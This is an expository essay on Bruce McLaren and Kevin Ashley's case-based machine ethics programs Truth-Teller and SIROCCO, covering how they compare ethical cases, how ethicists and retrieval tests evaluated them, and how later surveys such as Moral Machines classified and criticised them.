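# Influence and Critiques of Bruce McLaren's Case-Based Machine Ethics Models

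## How Truth-Teller and SIROCCO compare ethical cases

Truth-Teller and SIROCCO are computer programs from the 1990s and early 2000s that help people reason about ethical problems by comparing cases. Truth-Teller compares two dilemmas about whether to tell the truth and writes out their relevant similarities and differences. SIROCCO takes a single engineering ethics case and retrieves ethics code provisions and past cases that may be relevant to it. Both are early work in machine ethics, the study of whether and how computers could reason about moral questions.

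Bruce McLaren developed SIROCCO during his doctorate at the University of Pittsburgh, which he finished in 1999 under Kevin Ashley. The two had already built Truth-Teller. Ashley came to ethics from law, and his CV lists a 2002 fellowship of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence for modelling case-based reasoning in both fields. McLaren later moved to Carnegie Mellon University, where he has worked mostly on educational technology.

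### Case-based reasoning and casuistry

*Computational Models of Ethical Reasoning* (McLaren, 2006) places both programs within case-based reasoning, an AI method that handles a new problem by finding similar past cases and using what people concluded in them. Lawyers often work this way, and Ashley's earlier program HYPO imitated them. It analysed a new dispute, retrieved relevant precedents, chose the best ones for each side and produced an argument, a counterargument and a rebuttal.

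The counterpart in ethics is casuistry, which compares a problem with settled or paradigm cases instead of deducing an answer from a theory. Harris (2004), in *Methodologies for Case Studies in Engineering Ethics*, lists it among the techniques that rely on moral intuitions rather than moral theories. Casuistry was reviving in medical ethics when McLaren and Ashley began, and they drew on a procedure that the ethicist Carson Strong had published in 1988. In Strong's procedure, the reasoner first identifies the middle-level principles and professional duties that apply and the available courses of action, then works out the morally relevant ways in which cases of this type can differ. For each option, the reasoner finds a paradigm case, real or hypothetical, in which that option would be justifiable, and finally asks which paradigm the present case most resembles.

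McLaren and Ashley (1995), in *Case-Based Comparative Evaluation in TRUTH-TELLER*, call ethics and law "weak analytic domains", in which people must justify their decisions with arguments but cannot formally prove which answer is correct. McLaren (2003), in *Extensionally Defining Principles and Cases in Ethics*, attributes the difficulty to the gap between principles and facts. Principles are abstract and "open-textured", meaning that their wording leaves open which new situations they cover. An engineer who accepts a duty to protect the public must still work out whether a particular drum of waste, or a particular silence towards a client, falls under that duty before deducing what to do.

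The 2011 book chapter *Computational Models of Ethical Reasoning*, which shares its title with the 2006 article, adds that philosophers do not agree on which ethical theory is best, and that every candidate is hard to program without simplifying assumptions and subjective interpretation. This difficulty is separate from the gap between principle and fact, which would remain even if everyone accepted utilitarianism. The chapter also concludes rather quickly that tools such as first-order logic are not applicable at all because principles are not easy to apply deductively. Truth-Teller contains many rules and a stock of principles, but it uses them to compare cases and does not derive an answer.

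### What Truth-Teller takes in

A person must first describe each dilemma in the program's formal vocabulary, which takes a good deal of work. The description names the truth teller, who faces the decision; the truth receiver, who would hear the truth; and anyone else the decision affects. It links these actors using a taxonomy of about 80 relationships. Some are concrete, such as family and commercial ties, and others are abstract, such as relations of high trust, minimal trust or authority.

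The possible actions come next. They always include telling the truth and not telling it, either by lying or by staying silent. Some cases offer another option. In one of McLaren and Ashley's examples, Rick's father is having an affair that Rick's mother does not know about, and Rick could speak to his father before deciding whether to tell her.

Each action has reasons attached to it. The program arranges all its reasons in a hierarchy adapted from Sissela Bok's book *Lying*, with four general reasons at the top (fairness, veracity, producing benefit and avoiding harm) and every more specific reason under one of them. Each reason is also labeled with how critical its consequences are, whether it is altruistic and whether an ethical principle supports it. The descriptions include selfish reasons, such as hope of financial gain, because one aim of the work was to have the program separate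 selfish reasons from selfless ones.

### Victor and Terry

The published example pairs a lawyer with a baseball coach. Victor is a young lawyer running his own business, and a client needs a complex transaction of a kind that Victor has never handled. Should Victor tell the client? Terry coaches a little league team and discovers halfway through the season that the star player, Sammie, is three months over age. Should Terry ignore this? The truth receiver in Terry's case is the league authority. The descriptions of the two cases contain these reasons:

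| Case | Reasons to tell the truth | Reasons to keep silent |
|---|---|---|
| Victor | Give the client information that a consumer needs; disclose professional inexperience; avoid an unknown future harm to the client; build goodwill for Victor's own future benefit | Financial gain; professional status |
| Terry | Set an example of honesty for children; uphold the rules of the game | Competitive advantage for the team; spare Sammie emotional distress |

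Truth-Teller compares the two cases in four phases. In the *alignment* phase, it matches similar reasons, relationships and actions, and marks any that have no match. Terry's wish to set an example for children has no counterpart in Victor's case, so the program labels it a distinction. Victor's two reasons about disclosure do not literally match Terry's reason about the rules of a game, but all three fall under fairness in the hierarchy, so the program links them as an abstract match.

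In *qualification*, the program assesses how much each reason weighs, first taking each case by itself. It rates Victor's reason to disclose inexperience high in trust and duty because it concerns a professional adviser and a client. It classes the reason as principled because the program includes a principle that professionals should disclose their inexperience to people who depend on them, and as altruistic because the client benefits. It rates criticality as average because the story mentions no grave consequences. Terry's reason to uphold the rules gets the same ratings, except that trust and duty are only average, because a coach normally owes players on other teams much less than a lawyer owes a client.

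The program can then compare the two. McLaren and Ashley define reason X as stronger than reason Y if X has higher criticality, or if X rates higher on at least one of trust, duty, altruism and principle and lower on none of them. Here the shared reason, fairness, has equal criticality in both cases. It rates higher on trust and duty in Victor's case and the same on altruism and principle, so it is stronger in his case.

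This rule does not rank every pair of reasons. If two reasons were equally critical, but one had more trust behind it and the other were more altruistic, neither would be stronger. Read literally, the rule can also rank each of two reasons above the other, when one leads on criticality and the other on trust. The result for Victor depends on the general classification of lawyers and clients as a high-trust relationship. The story includes nothing about how much this client relies on Victor.

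In *marshaling*, the program selects which of these findings to present based on how the two cases compare. Cases may be comparable because they share reasons on both sides of the choice or because their possible consequences are similarly grave. They may also share reasons on only one side, or they may not be comparable because no reasons match or the consequences differ too much in gravity. Victor and Terry share fairness as a reason to tell the truth and producing benefit as a reason not to, so their dilemmas are comparable by their reasons. The program therefore begins with the similarities, then collects material for arguing that telling the truth has better support in one case or the other. Fairness is both a similarity between the cases and, at a finer level of detail, a difference.

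*Interpretation* turns the selection into English. The program follows a path through a network of sentence types, with a different part for each kind of comparison, and each step produces roughly one sentence. For Victor and Terry, the text first explains the shared reasons. It then argues for Victor that fairness is stronger there because of the higher level of trust and duty towards the client. The longer argument for Terry is that Terry can set an example for children and that the competitive advantage from keeping quiet is probably small. It adds that all of Terry's reasons for honesty are principled and altruistic, whereas Victor has the selfish motive of building goodwill.

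Truth-Teller produces quite different text about Victor's case when it compares it with Josh's. Josh meets a murderer who has killed two of his three former wives and wants to know where the third, Josh's neighbour Judy, lives. The program opens with the danger to Judy's life and calls the dilemmas difficult to compare. It then lists Victor's reasons, describing them as far less critical, and does not argue which of the two has the better case for telling the truth. This is what McLaren and Ashley mean by sensitivity to context. A program that always listed the shared reasons first would have missed the danger to Judy, which is the only thing about the pair that matters much.

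Truth-Teller makes the kind of comparison that the last step of Strong's procedure requires, but it does not carry out the whole procedure. A person has to choose the two cases, and the program has no information about whether either one is a paradigm.

### SIROCCO and the meaning of a principle

SIROCCO (System for Intelligent Retrieval of Operationalized Cases and COdes) was designed to find the cases worth comparing. In *Case Representation, Acquisition, and Retrieval in SIROCCO*, McLaren and Ashley (1999) describe its intended users as engineers and students analysing new cases. Its material comes from the Board of Ethical Review of the US National Society of Professional Engineers, which created the board in 1954 to give expert opinion on how the society's code of ethics applies to specific circumstances. The board has seven licensed members and has published more than 650 opinions.

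McLaren and Ashley read hundreds of professional ethics opinions and noticed something about how the experts explained themselves. Two of the NSPE board's opinions on hazardous waste illustrate it, though SIROCCO's collection may not have included them. In Case 92-6, from the *Public Welfare* series, a field technician at an environmental engineering firm samples the contents of drums on a client's property. From past experience, the technician suspects that analysis would show the contents to be hazardous waste, which would legally require steps such as notifying federal and state authorities. The technician asks the supervising engineer what to do with the samples.

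The board later considered a dispute over an alleged hazardous material processing facility. It began its opinion, which NSPE also publishes, by describing in general terms an engineer's responsibilities to public health and safety and the competing obligations to employers and clients. It soon turned to Case 92-6 and reviewed the drums, the technician's experience and the legal requirements.

The phrase "public health and safety" could cover nearly anything an engineer does. Reading it alongside a specific case, such as the one involving the drums, makes it clearer what the principle requires. McLaren uses the word "operationalization" for the way experts tie an abstract principle to specific facts when they explain a decision. As these ties accumulate, they form what he calls an extensional definition of the principle, which gives its meaning through the cases to which people have applied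 it. An intensional definition instead states a general condition, as "divisible by two" does for even numbers.

A list of past applications cannot by itself settle a case that is not on the list, so SIROCCO also uses case-based reasoning. If a new set of facts resembles facts to which the board has already tied a principle, that principle is a good candidate for the new case too. McLaren and Ashley (2000) make this the hypothesis behind SIROCCO in *Assessing Relevance with Extensionally Defined Principles and Cases*, and they tested it by measuring how well the program predicted which principles and past cases were relevant. This is a more modest goal than judging what is right, because a program can predict relevance without determining what the engineer should do.

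### From a new case to a list of suggestions

As with Truth-Teller, a person must write each case in a formal vocabulary before SIROCCO can use it. SIROCCO uses the Ethics Transcription Language, which McLaren and Ashley describe as "limited but expressive". The early design represented each case as a detailed chronology of its facts. Different people will describe the same events differently, so McLaren and Ashley also built a web tool for entering cases that encouraged some consistency.

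SIROCCO then retrieves cases in two stages. It first picks out candidates from its collection, then compares them with the new case by structural mapping, which pairs the elements of two cases so that the relations among them also correspond. Suppose that a surveyor's assistant sees what looks like asbestos in a client's building and asks the supervising engineer what to put in the report. The earlier case involved a drum of chemicals instead of asbestos, but in both cases a junior employee suspects a danger, a supervisor has to respond, and a client stands to lose from disclosure, so the roles match. Two long chronologies can usually be paired in many ways, and SIROCCO looks for a good one with A* search, a standard method that keeps extending whichever partial solution looks most promising.

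The program draws its suggestions from matching cases, using the links the board made between facts, code provisions and earlier cases. In the asbestos example, if Case 92-6 matched well, the program could suggest that the user read that case and any provisions the board had tied to its facts.

Sometimes nothing in the collection matches well. McLaren and Ashley (2001) concluded that in such cases SIROCCO would do better to report that it lacked the knowledge to make suggestions. They added three rules that use information about the program's matching process to help it determine when to do this.

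### What the user receives

Truth-Teller produces a page of prose about two dilemmas, and SIROCCO produces a set of code provisions and past cases to consult. Neither program gives a verdict. *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles* (2020) also notes this and contrasts them with MedEthEx, a medical ethics program that does conclude that an action is right or wrong. Truth-Teller comes closest to a judgment when it prints an argument that honesty has better support in Victor's case than in Terry's, but the next paragraph of its output argues for the opposite ranking. Even a firm ranking would not settle whether Victor should tell the client, because telling the truth could be right in both cases even if it has better support in one.

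## Tests of the programs and the limits they reveal

McLaren and Ashley asked ethicists to grade Truth-Teller's prose, and they tested how well SIROCCO predicted which code provisions and past cases were relevant to a new case. They could not test the programs by counting right answers because neither one gives a verdict.

### Five ethicists grade Truth-Teller

For their 1995 test, McLaren and Ashley had Truth-Teller compare 20 randomly selected pairs of cases. They mixed its texts with two comparisons by people, a graduate student in medical ethics and a law professor. Five ethicists graded the texts, knowing that some came from people and some from a program, but not which ones or how many. They were told to grade each text as they would a college undergraduate's short answer, and to ignore clumsy wording unless it seriously affected the substance.

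Each text received three grades from 1 to 10. On reasonableness, 1 meant "totally unreasonable, wrong-headed" and 10 meant very reasonable and sophisticated. Completeness ran from inadequate and shallow to comprehensive and deep, and context sensitivity from very insensitive to perceptive. In a further experiment, the ethicists read five texts in which Truth-Teller compared Victor, the inexperienced lawyer, with five different people, including Terry and Josh. This time they graded the five texts as a set. The mean scores were:

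| Texts | Reasonableness | Completeness | Context sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth-Teller, 20 random pairs | 6.3 | 6.2 | 6.1 |
| Human writers, two texts | 8.2 | 7.7 | 7.8 |
| Truth-Teller, Victor and five others | 6.7 | 6.9 | 7.0 |

The two human writers' texts scored very differently. One had the highest mean of all 22 texts on every scale (9, 8.8 and 8.8), and the human averages imply means of about 7.4, 6.6 and 6.8 for the other. Two of Truth-Teller's 20 texts scored higher than the weaker human text on all three scales. McLaren and Ashley found this encouraging, since they mainly wanted to know whether the program's comparisons were at least "within range" of human ones. They concluded that Truth-Teller makes mostly reasonable comparisons, though not as good as people's.

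McLaren and Ashley acknowledged that two texts are too few to establish how well people do this task. The human writers also worked on different pairs of cases than the program did, so some of the gap could come from the pairs themselves. McLaren and Ashley thought it was too early for a direct contest because the test was meant to guide further development.

Two of the five graders had links to the project. Carson Strong had devised the casuistic procedure that McLaren and Ashley drew on, and Matthew Keefer worked with Ashley, including on *Ethical Reasoning Strategies and Their Relation to Case-Based Instruction* (1996), a study of how the ways people reason about ethics relate to teaching with cases. Because the graders did not know who had written which text, they could not simply favour the program. But a panel that included ethicists hostile to casuistry might have given every text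 lower marks, including those written by humans.

Context sensitivity was Truth-Teller's lowest score on the random pairs (6.1) and its highest on the Victor set (7.0). McLaren and Ashley say the score rose because the program's adjustments are easier to notice when one case appears repeatedly. This is plausible, but the rise is weak evidence for it because the two tests used different pairs and different grading methods.

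In their written critiques, several of the ethicists objected that Truth-Teller did no hypothetical analysis. It treated the facts of a dilemma as fixed, whereas a person thinking about Victor might ask whether he could bring in an experienced colleague, or whether the client would still hire him at a lower fee. McLaren and Ashley accepted that Truth-Teller would need a more elaborate representation of reasons, actions and actors to handle such "what if" questions. They considered adding factors like those in Ashley's earlier legal work.

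The ethicists also tended to question Truth-Teller's abstract matches between different reasons. One doubted that "producing benefit" was a useful link between improving one's professional status and making money. McLaren and Ashley suggested that a narrower heading, such as selfish job benefits, might work better. They also suggested that people might usually look for exact matches when they think about ethical dilemmas. This would be a more serious problem, because Victor and Terry, the program's main published example, have no reasons that match exactly, and without abstract matches the program would find no shared reasons between them.

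### SIROCCO's predictions

McLaren reported two tests of SIROCCO in 2003. One was an ablation experiment, which compared SIROCCO with a version of itself that did not use operationalization information, the links that the Board of Ethical Review had made between principles and facts. The other compared it with a full-text retrieval program, which searches the text of the cases without using those links. SIROCCO did better in both. McLaren and Ashley had also reported in 2000 that this information made predictions more accurate than those of competing approaches that lacked it.

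The ablation experiment is the better test of McLaren's hypothesis. The two versions of the program differ only in the links, so the links probably explain the difference in results. The full-text comparison is harder to interpret because SIROCCO also had structured descriptions of the cases, written by a person. But it is closer to the practical question of whether writing those descriptions is worthwhile, since a text search does not need them. A search for words could easily miss that a drum of chemicals raises the same problem for an engineer as asbestos in a ceiling.

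A test of this kind compares a program's suggestions with the provisions and past cases that the board cited in its own opinion. Precision (*P*) is the share of the suggestions that the board also cited, and recall (*R*) is the share of the board's citations that the program found. A standard score in information retrieval, the F-measure, combines them:

*F* = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

Suppose the board cites four items in its opinion on the asbestos case. One program suggests six items, including three of the board's four. Its precision is 3/6, or 0.5, and its recall is 3/4, or 0.75, so *F* = 0.75/1.25 = 0.6. A more cautious program suggests only two items, both of which the board cited. Its precision is 1 and its recall is 0.5, so *F* is about 0.67. The cautious program scores higher even though it missed half of what the board cited. An engineer who would rather read a few irrelevant provisions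 than overlook an important one should prefer the first program.

### What agreement with the board can show

The president of NSPE appoints the board's members to interpret the society's code. Their citations are therefore good evidence of what the profession's official interpreters consider relevant. A program that predicts those citations could help an engineer who wants to know how the society would approach a case.

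The board's opinions are imperfect evidence of what is ethically relevant, because the code may leave out something important and the board may overlook something too. Suppose the board had never considered the risk to a junior technician's job when the technician reports a hazard. A program that relied on the board's past opinions would probably make the same omission, and the test would count this as a success. If the program did suggest a provision about fair treatment of employees that the board had not cited, the test would count that as an error.

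The same citations can also support different verdicts. Two engineers could cite the same provision on public safety and the same past case about drums, yet one could conclude that the waste must be reported to the authorities and the other that telling the client is enough. A perfect score would not show which of them was right. This matters less for SIROCCO than it would for a program that issued verdicts, because SIROCCO is meant to find material for a person to consider.

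The ethicists' grades for Truth-Teller come closer to measuring ethical quality, since a grader could mark down a text for a bad argument, but the grades are the opinions of five people applying the standards of an undergraduate assignment. Neither kind of test shows whether the programs help anyone make better decisions. To find out, researchers would have to give a program to engineers or students and compare their reasoning with that of similar people without it.

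### Who decides which facts matter

Both programs depend on hand-built representations of cases. The main criticism is that whoever builds them has already decided which facts matter, and that this decision may be the hardest part of the ethical problem.

Victor's three-sentence story doesn't mention goodwill, but the formal description of his case includes building goodwill for his own future benefit among his reasons to tell the truth. Truth-Teller then gives four reasons why Terry has the stronger case for honesty, two of which rely on Victor's goodwill motive. Another person could reasonably have left that motive out, so the ethicists who graded the text were partly grading the judgement of whoever had described the case.

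The problem is more serious for someone using SIROCCO at work, because the people who most need help noticing an ethical problem are the least likely to describe it in a way the program can use. The technician in the board's drum case had to recognise from experience that the contents might be hazardous. A less experienced technician might have thought only about how to label the samples and described the case without mentioning any suspected danger. SIROCCO would then have little basis for retrieving cases about public safety.

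A formal description can, however, prompt people to consider things they would otherwise skip. Truth-Teller's format, for example, requires them to list everyone the decision affects. The program also contributes to the analysis after the description is complete, as when it works out that fairness weighs more heavily in Victor's case than in Terry's.

Hand-built descriptions can also make a test too easy. Someone who has read the board's opinion knows which facts the board thought decisive, and may unintentionally emphasize them in describing the case. A fair test needs descriptions written by people who have seen only the facts. Even then, a published summary omits most of what happened, whereas an engineer facing a new problem has to pick out the relevant facts from site visits, emails and conversations.

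McLaren and Ashley addressed part of this problem in 1999. They built the web tool that encouraged consistent descriptions and tested how sensitive the first stage of retrieval was to small variations in how a case was described. If every small difference changed the results, the advice would depend on who had entered the case.

A program can be too sensitive to differences in how people describe a case, or not sensitive enough. It should retrieve the same cases whether a person writes that the technician "informed" the supervisor or "told" the supervisor. It should probably retrieve different ones when a description leaves out the technician's suspicion, even if the suspicion takes up only one line. Consistent descriptions can also be inaccurate, since two people with the same training may overlook the same fact.

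Careful readers can disagree even when they share a scheme and have time to discuss it. In *Implementations in Machine Ethics*, Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues (2020) surveyed 49 papers describing 48 systems. Two philosophers and a computer scientist classified the papers by the ethical theory each system used. The team had already tested the categories on a third of the papers and clarified the parts that led to inconsistent results. After several rounds of discussion, the assessors still could not agree on four papers. Classifying technical papers is probably easier than deciding which facts in a story are morally important.

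Other researchers tried to automate the descriptions. Dehghani, Tomai and colleagues (2008), in *An Integrated Reasoning Approach to Moral Decision-Making*, built a program called MoralDM to model psychological findings about moral decisions. It used a natural language system to turn material from psychological studies into formal descriptions. One purpose was "to reduce tailorability", researchers' freedom to adjust a description until the program gives the result they want. This helps limit researchers' bias, but the program still depends on what the original story includes, as do today's language models that take cases in ordinary prose.

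### Narrow domains

Truth-Teller deals only with dilemmas about telling the truth, and SIROCCO only with cases under one engineering society's code of ethics. Good results in these domains do not show that the methods would work elsewhere. Every Truth-Teller case has a truth teller, a truth receiver and a choice about disclosure, so the program always has some actions to match. A hospital's decision about which patient should receive a scarce drug has no truth receiver, so someone would have to design a new format before the program could compare such cases.

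SIROCCO's method looks easier to transfer, since many professions have codes of ethics. But it also needs a large collection of cases in which experts have explained how the code applies, and few machine ethics projects seem to have one. *Computational Machine Ethics* (Zhong, Song and colleagues, 2025) lists three works that draw on examples from experts, including McLaren and Ashley's 1999 paper, and nine that draw on surveys of the general public. The list is meant to be representative, not exhaustive, so these numbers are only a rough guide. Still, asking many people for quick judgements is much easier than having a panel write reasoned opinions for decades.

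McLaren's account of principles suggests a reply to the criticism. If a principle gets much of its meaning from the cases experts have applied it to, then a program needs cases from the domain it will work in. Casuists would expect this too. In Strong's procedure, the reasoner asks how cases "of this type" can differ, which assumes that the reasoner has already narrowed the field. On this view, a program that covered all of ethics would need many collections of cases, even if its general principles were more sophisticated.

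I find no such easy reply for problems that cross the boundary between domains.

Suppose the supervisor in the asbestos case tells the assistant to leave the suspicion out of the report. This is both an engineering case and a dilemma about honesty. Truth-Teller has a detailed scheme for weighing reasons to disclose, and SIROCCO has the board's opinions on public safety, but neither program can use what the other contains.

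### McLaren's own doubts and the planned tutor

In his 2011 chapter, McLaren writes that the premises, beliefs and principles behind people's ethical decisions vary widely, are not fully understood by anyone, and are often bound up with religious belief. He asks how anyone could distil all this into a computer program. His objection that nobody can program an ethical theory without subjective interpretation also applies to his own programs, since someone had to interpret Victor's situation before Truth-Teller could compare it with another case.

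In 2005 McLaren planned to base an intelligent tutor for ethics on one of the two programs. They would suit teaching in some ways, since a student can learn from a comparison or a list of past cases without being given a verdict. Describing a case formally could also be a useful exercise, because the student must decide which facts matter. But a tutor would also need to handle the "what if" questions that the ethicists found missing from Truth-Teller, since teachers often change one fact in a case and ask whether the answer changes.

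McLaren does not appear to have built the tutor. The bibliography of his 2011 chapter includes no paper about one, and his own recent work listed there is about polite web-based tutors and creativity in students' online discussions. The bibliography does include a 2001 paper by Ilya Goldin, Ashley and Rosa Pinkus on PETE, a program to support ethics teaching, but PETE came four years before McLaren's plan.

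## How "Moral Machines" and later surveys judged the programs

Most published judgements of Truth-Teller and SIROCCO come from a field that took shape after McLaren and Ashley had built them. The American Association for Artificial Intelligence held a symposium on machine ethics in Crystal City, Virginia, in autumn 2005. The July/August 2006 issue of *IEEE Intelligent Systems* then published several articles on the subject, including McLaren's account of his two programs. *Why Machine Ethics?* (Allen, Wallach and Smit, 2006), in the same issue, begins with a runaway trolley that will kill five workers unless the driver steers it towards one. The driver has seconds to choose, whereas the lawyers and engineers in McLaren's cases usually have time to read and think.

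McLaren contributed a chapter to *Machine Ethics*, a 2011 Cambridge University Press volume edited by Michael Anderson and Susan Leigh Anderson. He opened the chapter by asking how machines could support people in ethical reasoning or, "even more significantly", replace them. His own programs only support people. Other researchers were more interested in machines that act on their own, and this affected how they judged his work.

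### The standard in "Moral Machines"

Wendell Wallach, of Yale's Interdisciplinary Center for Bioethics, and Colin Allen, a cognitive scientist at Indiana University, wrote *Moral Machines* (2009), the best-known early book on machine ethics. It has separate chapters on top-down approaches, which apply stated principles, bottom-up approaches, which learn from examples, and ways of merging the two. Wallach and Allen want to guide engineers in designing artificial moral agents, which they define as agents that monitor and regulate their own behaviour in light of the harm it may cause or the duties they may neglect. Such an agent need not be conscious, but they consider independence from direct human oversight crucial.

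Truth-Teller and SIROCCO do not meet this definition, because neither takes any action that it would need to regulate. Wallach and Allen illustrate the need for moral agents with the 2003 power blackout in the United States. Control systems at power plants started shutting down, leaving almost no time for anyone to intervene, so a program that suggested material for people to read would not have helped.

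Wallach and Allen also concluded that top-down ethical theories are computationally unworkable for real-time decisions, and doubted that any consistent set of laws could capture people's complex intuitions about right and wrong. McLaren had similar doubts about programming an ethical theory. He responded by leaving ethical decisions to people, while Wallach and Allen turned to research on emotion and on machines with a more human-like cognitive design.

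The reviewer of *Moral Machines* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews thought the book's general framework excellent but objected that its emphasis on autonomy could lead researchers to neglect other ways of preventing harm, such as keeping robots away from people or putting a responsible person in control. Surgical robots, for example, can work under medicine's strict ethical constraints because a surgeon controls them closely. The reviewer also argued that companies using data-mining software cannot justify avoiding human oversight by claiming the urgency of a power failure. The review does not discuss McLaren, but the argument supports his approach wherever people have time to deliberate, as Victor does when he can take an afternoon to decide what to tell his client.

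Wallach and Allen judged McLaren's work more directly in *A Conceptual and Computational Model of Moral Decision Making*, a paper with the computer scientist Stan Franklin. The paper groups his work with systems by the Andersons and by Marcello Guarini, who trained a neural network to classify cases of killing and letting die. It credits all three with some sensitivity to moral considerations, but calls them "rudimentary" and unable to accommodate the complexity of human decision making. Wallach, Franklin and Allen expected harder problems to require additional mechanisms.

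*Moral Machines* argues that full moral agency probably requires a sense of self, an understanding of other minds and of what information means, and at least a functional kind of consciousness. McLaren's programs clearly lack some of these. Truth-Teller has no model of what Victor's client believes or fears, and SIROCCO relies on its user to understand why a leaking drum matters.

Still, this judgement covers three very different projects in one sentence. Wallach and colleagues were also comparing them with the demands of LIDA, a general model of human cognition that they hoped to extend to moral decisions. A retrieval program would fail that comparison however well it retrieved cases. The criticism is more useful as a warning that adding cases to SIROCCO would not eventually enable it to make moral decisions, although McLaren did not expect it to.

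### Whether a program without verdicts is an ethical machine

McLaren holds that ethical problems are too ill-defined for a program to solve, and that the person who has to act should decide. A better program could refute the first claim but not the second, because the second is about responsibility rather than ability.

The Andersons' medical program MedEthEx challenges the claim about ability. As Zhong and colleagues describe it, an ethicist trains the program on real dilemmas. For each dilemma, the ethicist gives the most ethical action and estimates how strongly each possible action satisfies or violates several duties. The program forms a hypothesis about how the duties weigh against each other, then uses it to recommend an action in a new case. If ethicists agree about enough cases in a narrow field, a program may be able to learn how they balance its duties, even though nobody can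 define good ethical reasoning in general.

Engineering ethics under a single code might be such a field. SIROCCO could have gone further and suggested whatever the Board of Ethical Review had concluded in the most similar case. This would change less in practice than it seems, since an engineer who opens a past opinion will find the board's conclusion there anyway. But the engineer will also find the facts, and may notice that the earlier client had already agreed to test the drums while the present one refuses.

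People often use Moor's (2006) categories to consider whether a program that only informs counts as an ethical machine. Moor set them out in *The nature, importance, and difficulty of machine ethics*, another article in the *IEEE Intelligent Systems* issue. A cash machine is an *implicit ethical agent*. It handles money honestly because its programmers made it accurate, but it has no representation of honesty. An *explicit ethical agent* represents ethical principles and reasons with them.

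Writers describe Moor's second category, the explicit agent, in slightly different ways, which affects whether McLaren's programs qualify. For Zhong and colleagues, an explicit agent can represent ethical principles and analyse information with them. Truth-Teller seems to meet this description, since it uses a principle about professional inexperience to rate one of Victor's reasons. In remarks published by the Carnegie Council, however, Wallach described explicit agents as those that "actually engage in moral decision-making", which neither program does. Zhong and colleagues' own example, a chess program that represents the board and works out its next move, favours Wallach's stricter reading, because a program that only listed similar past games would not be playing chess.

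Tolmeijer and colleagues avoid the word "agent" and use "ethical machine" for any machine that implements some form of ethical theory. Both programs count as ethical machines by this definition, though they are probably not ethical agents. This seems to me the most accurate description of them.

Tolmeijer and colleagues also present a case for decision support, quoting Etzioni, who saw strong reasons to treat smart machines as partners instead of letting them function on their own. One of his reasons was that artificial general intelligence would not exist in the foreseeable future. This argument about ability has become less persuasive as AI has improved, but the argument from responsibility would apply even to a very capable machine.

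Tolmeijer and colleagues describe a range of support, from summarising the available data, through interpreting it and summarising possible actions, to preselecting the best action. SIROCCO is near the beginning of this range because it finds material for a person to interpret. Truth-Teller does some of the interpretation itself, and MedEthEx recommends an action.

However, if the decision is left to a person, an engineer who wants to avoid a dispute with a client could pick the one case on SIROCCO's list in which the board accepted silence. A program that gave a verdict would make this harder, although the engineer could also ignore the verdict.

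### Why two surveys disagree

Tolmeijer and colleagues classify both programs as top-down, while Zhong and colleagues classify them as bottom-up. Yet both groups took the distinction between top-down and bottom-up from the same 2005 work by Allen, Smit and Wallach.

Surveys apply the distinction between top-down and bottom-up approaches differently. For Tolmeijer and colleagues, an approach is top-down if people translate existing knowledge into a form that a machine can use, and bottom-up if the machine learns from labelled data. McLaren and Ashley wrote the case descriptions by hand and neither program learns, so both are top-down under this definition. Zhong and colleagues put more weight on whether a system's guidance comes from a theory or from examples, so they count case-based reasoning as bottom-up, even though they call it "non-learning". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's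 *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* also lists casuistry under bottom-up approaches.

SIROCCO is especially hard to classify because McLaren defines its principles extensionally, so they are not really separate from its examples. Readers may see a system of rules or a system built from examples, depending on whether they concentrate on the code of ethics or the board's opinions. Tolmeijer and colleagues label SIROCCO deontological, meaning that it judges actions by rules or duties, apparently because they concentrate on the code.

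Zhong and colleagues discuss SIROCCO's examples under descriptive ethics, the study of how people actually make moral judgements. That category is odd for opinions meant to establish what engineers *ought* to do, but it suits a program that McLaren and Ashley tested on how well it predicted the board's citations.

Tolmeijer and colleagues label Truth-Teller particularist. Particularism is the view that the moral weight of a feature depends on the situation, so no general principle settles every case. Guarini's neural network was the only other purely particularist system in their survey. They suggest that general rules are easier to program, because a particularist machine would have to recognise which features matter in each new situation and extrapolate without relying on generalisations.

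Truth-Teller does only part of this. It weighs fairness differently for Victor and Terry, but it uses the same rule to compare every pair of reasons, and a person has already decided which side of the choice each reason supports. A strict particularist would object to the fixed rule, since high trust might strengthen a reason in one case and make no difference in another. Truth-Teller is closer to casuistry, which can use general principles as long as it compares cases to work out how those principles apply.

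It is also hard to see why the two programs should have different labels. Tolmeijer and colleagues say that case-based methods come closest to implementing particularism, and SIROCCO is case-based.

Tolmeijer and colleagues' classification of what the programs produce is harder to defend. They list both under "judgment provision", which they define as judging an action in a given scenario, for example as acceptable or unacceptable. Neither program does this, and Zhong and colleagues are right that both stop short of an ethical conclusion. The category "model representation", which covers attempts to represent a dilemma or expert guidelines faithfully, fits them better. Tolmeijer and colleagues asked 45 researchers whose systems they had classified to check a draft, and changed the entries for four papers as a result. But only 18 replied, so a few doubtful labels could easily have remained.

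Zhong and colleagues admit that this sorting is partly subjective and that one author can reasonably call a technique top-down while another calls it bottom-up. The labels can also mislead readers who use them to guess a program's weaknesses. Zhong and colleagues warn that systems relying purely on learning are opaque, but SIROCCO can show its user the past cases behind a suggestion. Its weaknesses come from both approaches. Errors in translating cases are a typical top-down risk, and gaps in the collection are a problem for any system that depends on examples.

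### Whether case-based reasoning is outdated

Zhong and colleagues call case-based reasoning "noticeably outdated" in machine ethics. They attribute this to machine learning, which also aims to make decisions from examples and seems to them more scalable and efficient.

Zhong and colleagues are right about what researchers now do. Their table of bottom-up work lists ten papers that use machine learning and only two, on Truth-Teller and SIROCCO, that use case-based reasoning. Tolmeijer and colleagues had already found case-based reasoning to be among the least popular techniques. Researchers have not abandoned it, though. Zhong and colleagues also describe a 2024 design for an elder-care robot that uses it to decide when to bend a rule.

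Their explanation fits McLaren's programs less well, because the programs were not meant to make decisions from examples. A neural network trained on the board's opinions might very accurately label engineers' conduct in new cases as ethical or unethical, but an engineer who had to explain a decision to a client would still want to read a relevant opinion and see how the board had argued. SIROCCO was designed to find such opinions. Zhong and colleagues say that it did not match a human reasoner but was much more accurate than most other methods of its time.

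Greater scale can also change the kind of data a system learns from. Zhong and colleagues report that the Moral Machine experiment, an online survey about accidents involving self-driving cars, collected more than 40 million decisions, far more data than the Board of Ethical Review's collection contains. But each decision records which of two outcomes someone chose, so collecting more of them would not supply what a board opinion does, an explanation of how a principle applies to the facts.

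Delphi, a 2021 model that answers moral questions about everyday situations, used much more data than McLaren's case-based programs. Zhong and colleagues describe two kinds of criticism of it. People found that rewording a question could change the answer, and Talat and colleagues argued that automating ethical decisions in this way inhibits debate. Newer models may well be more consistent, but that would not address the concern about public debate.

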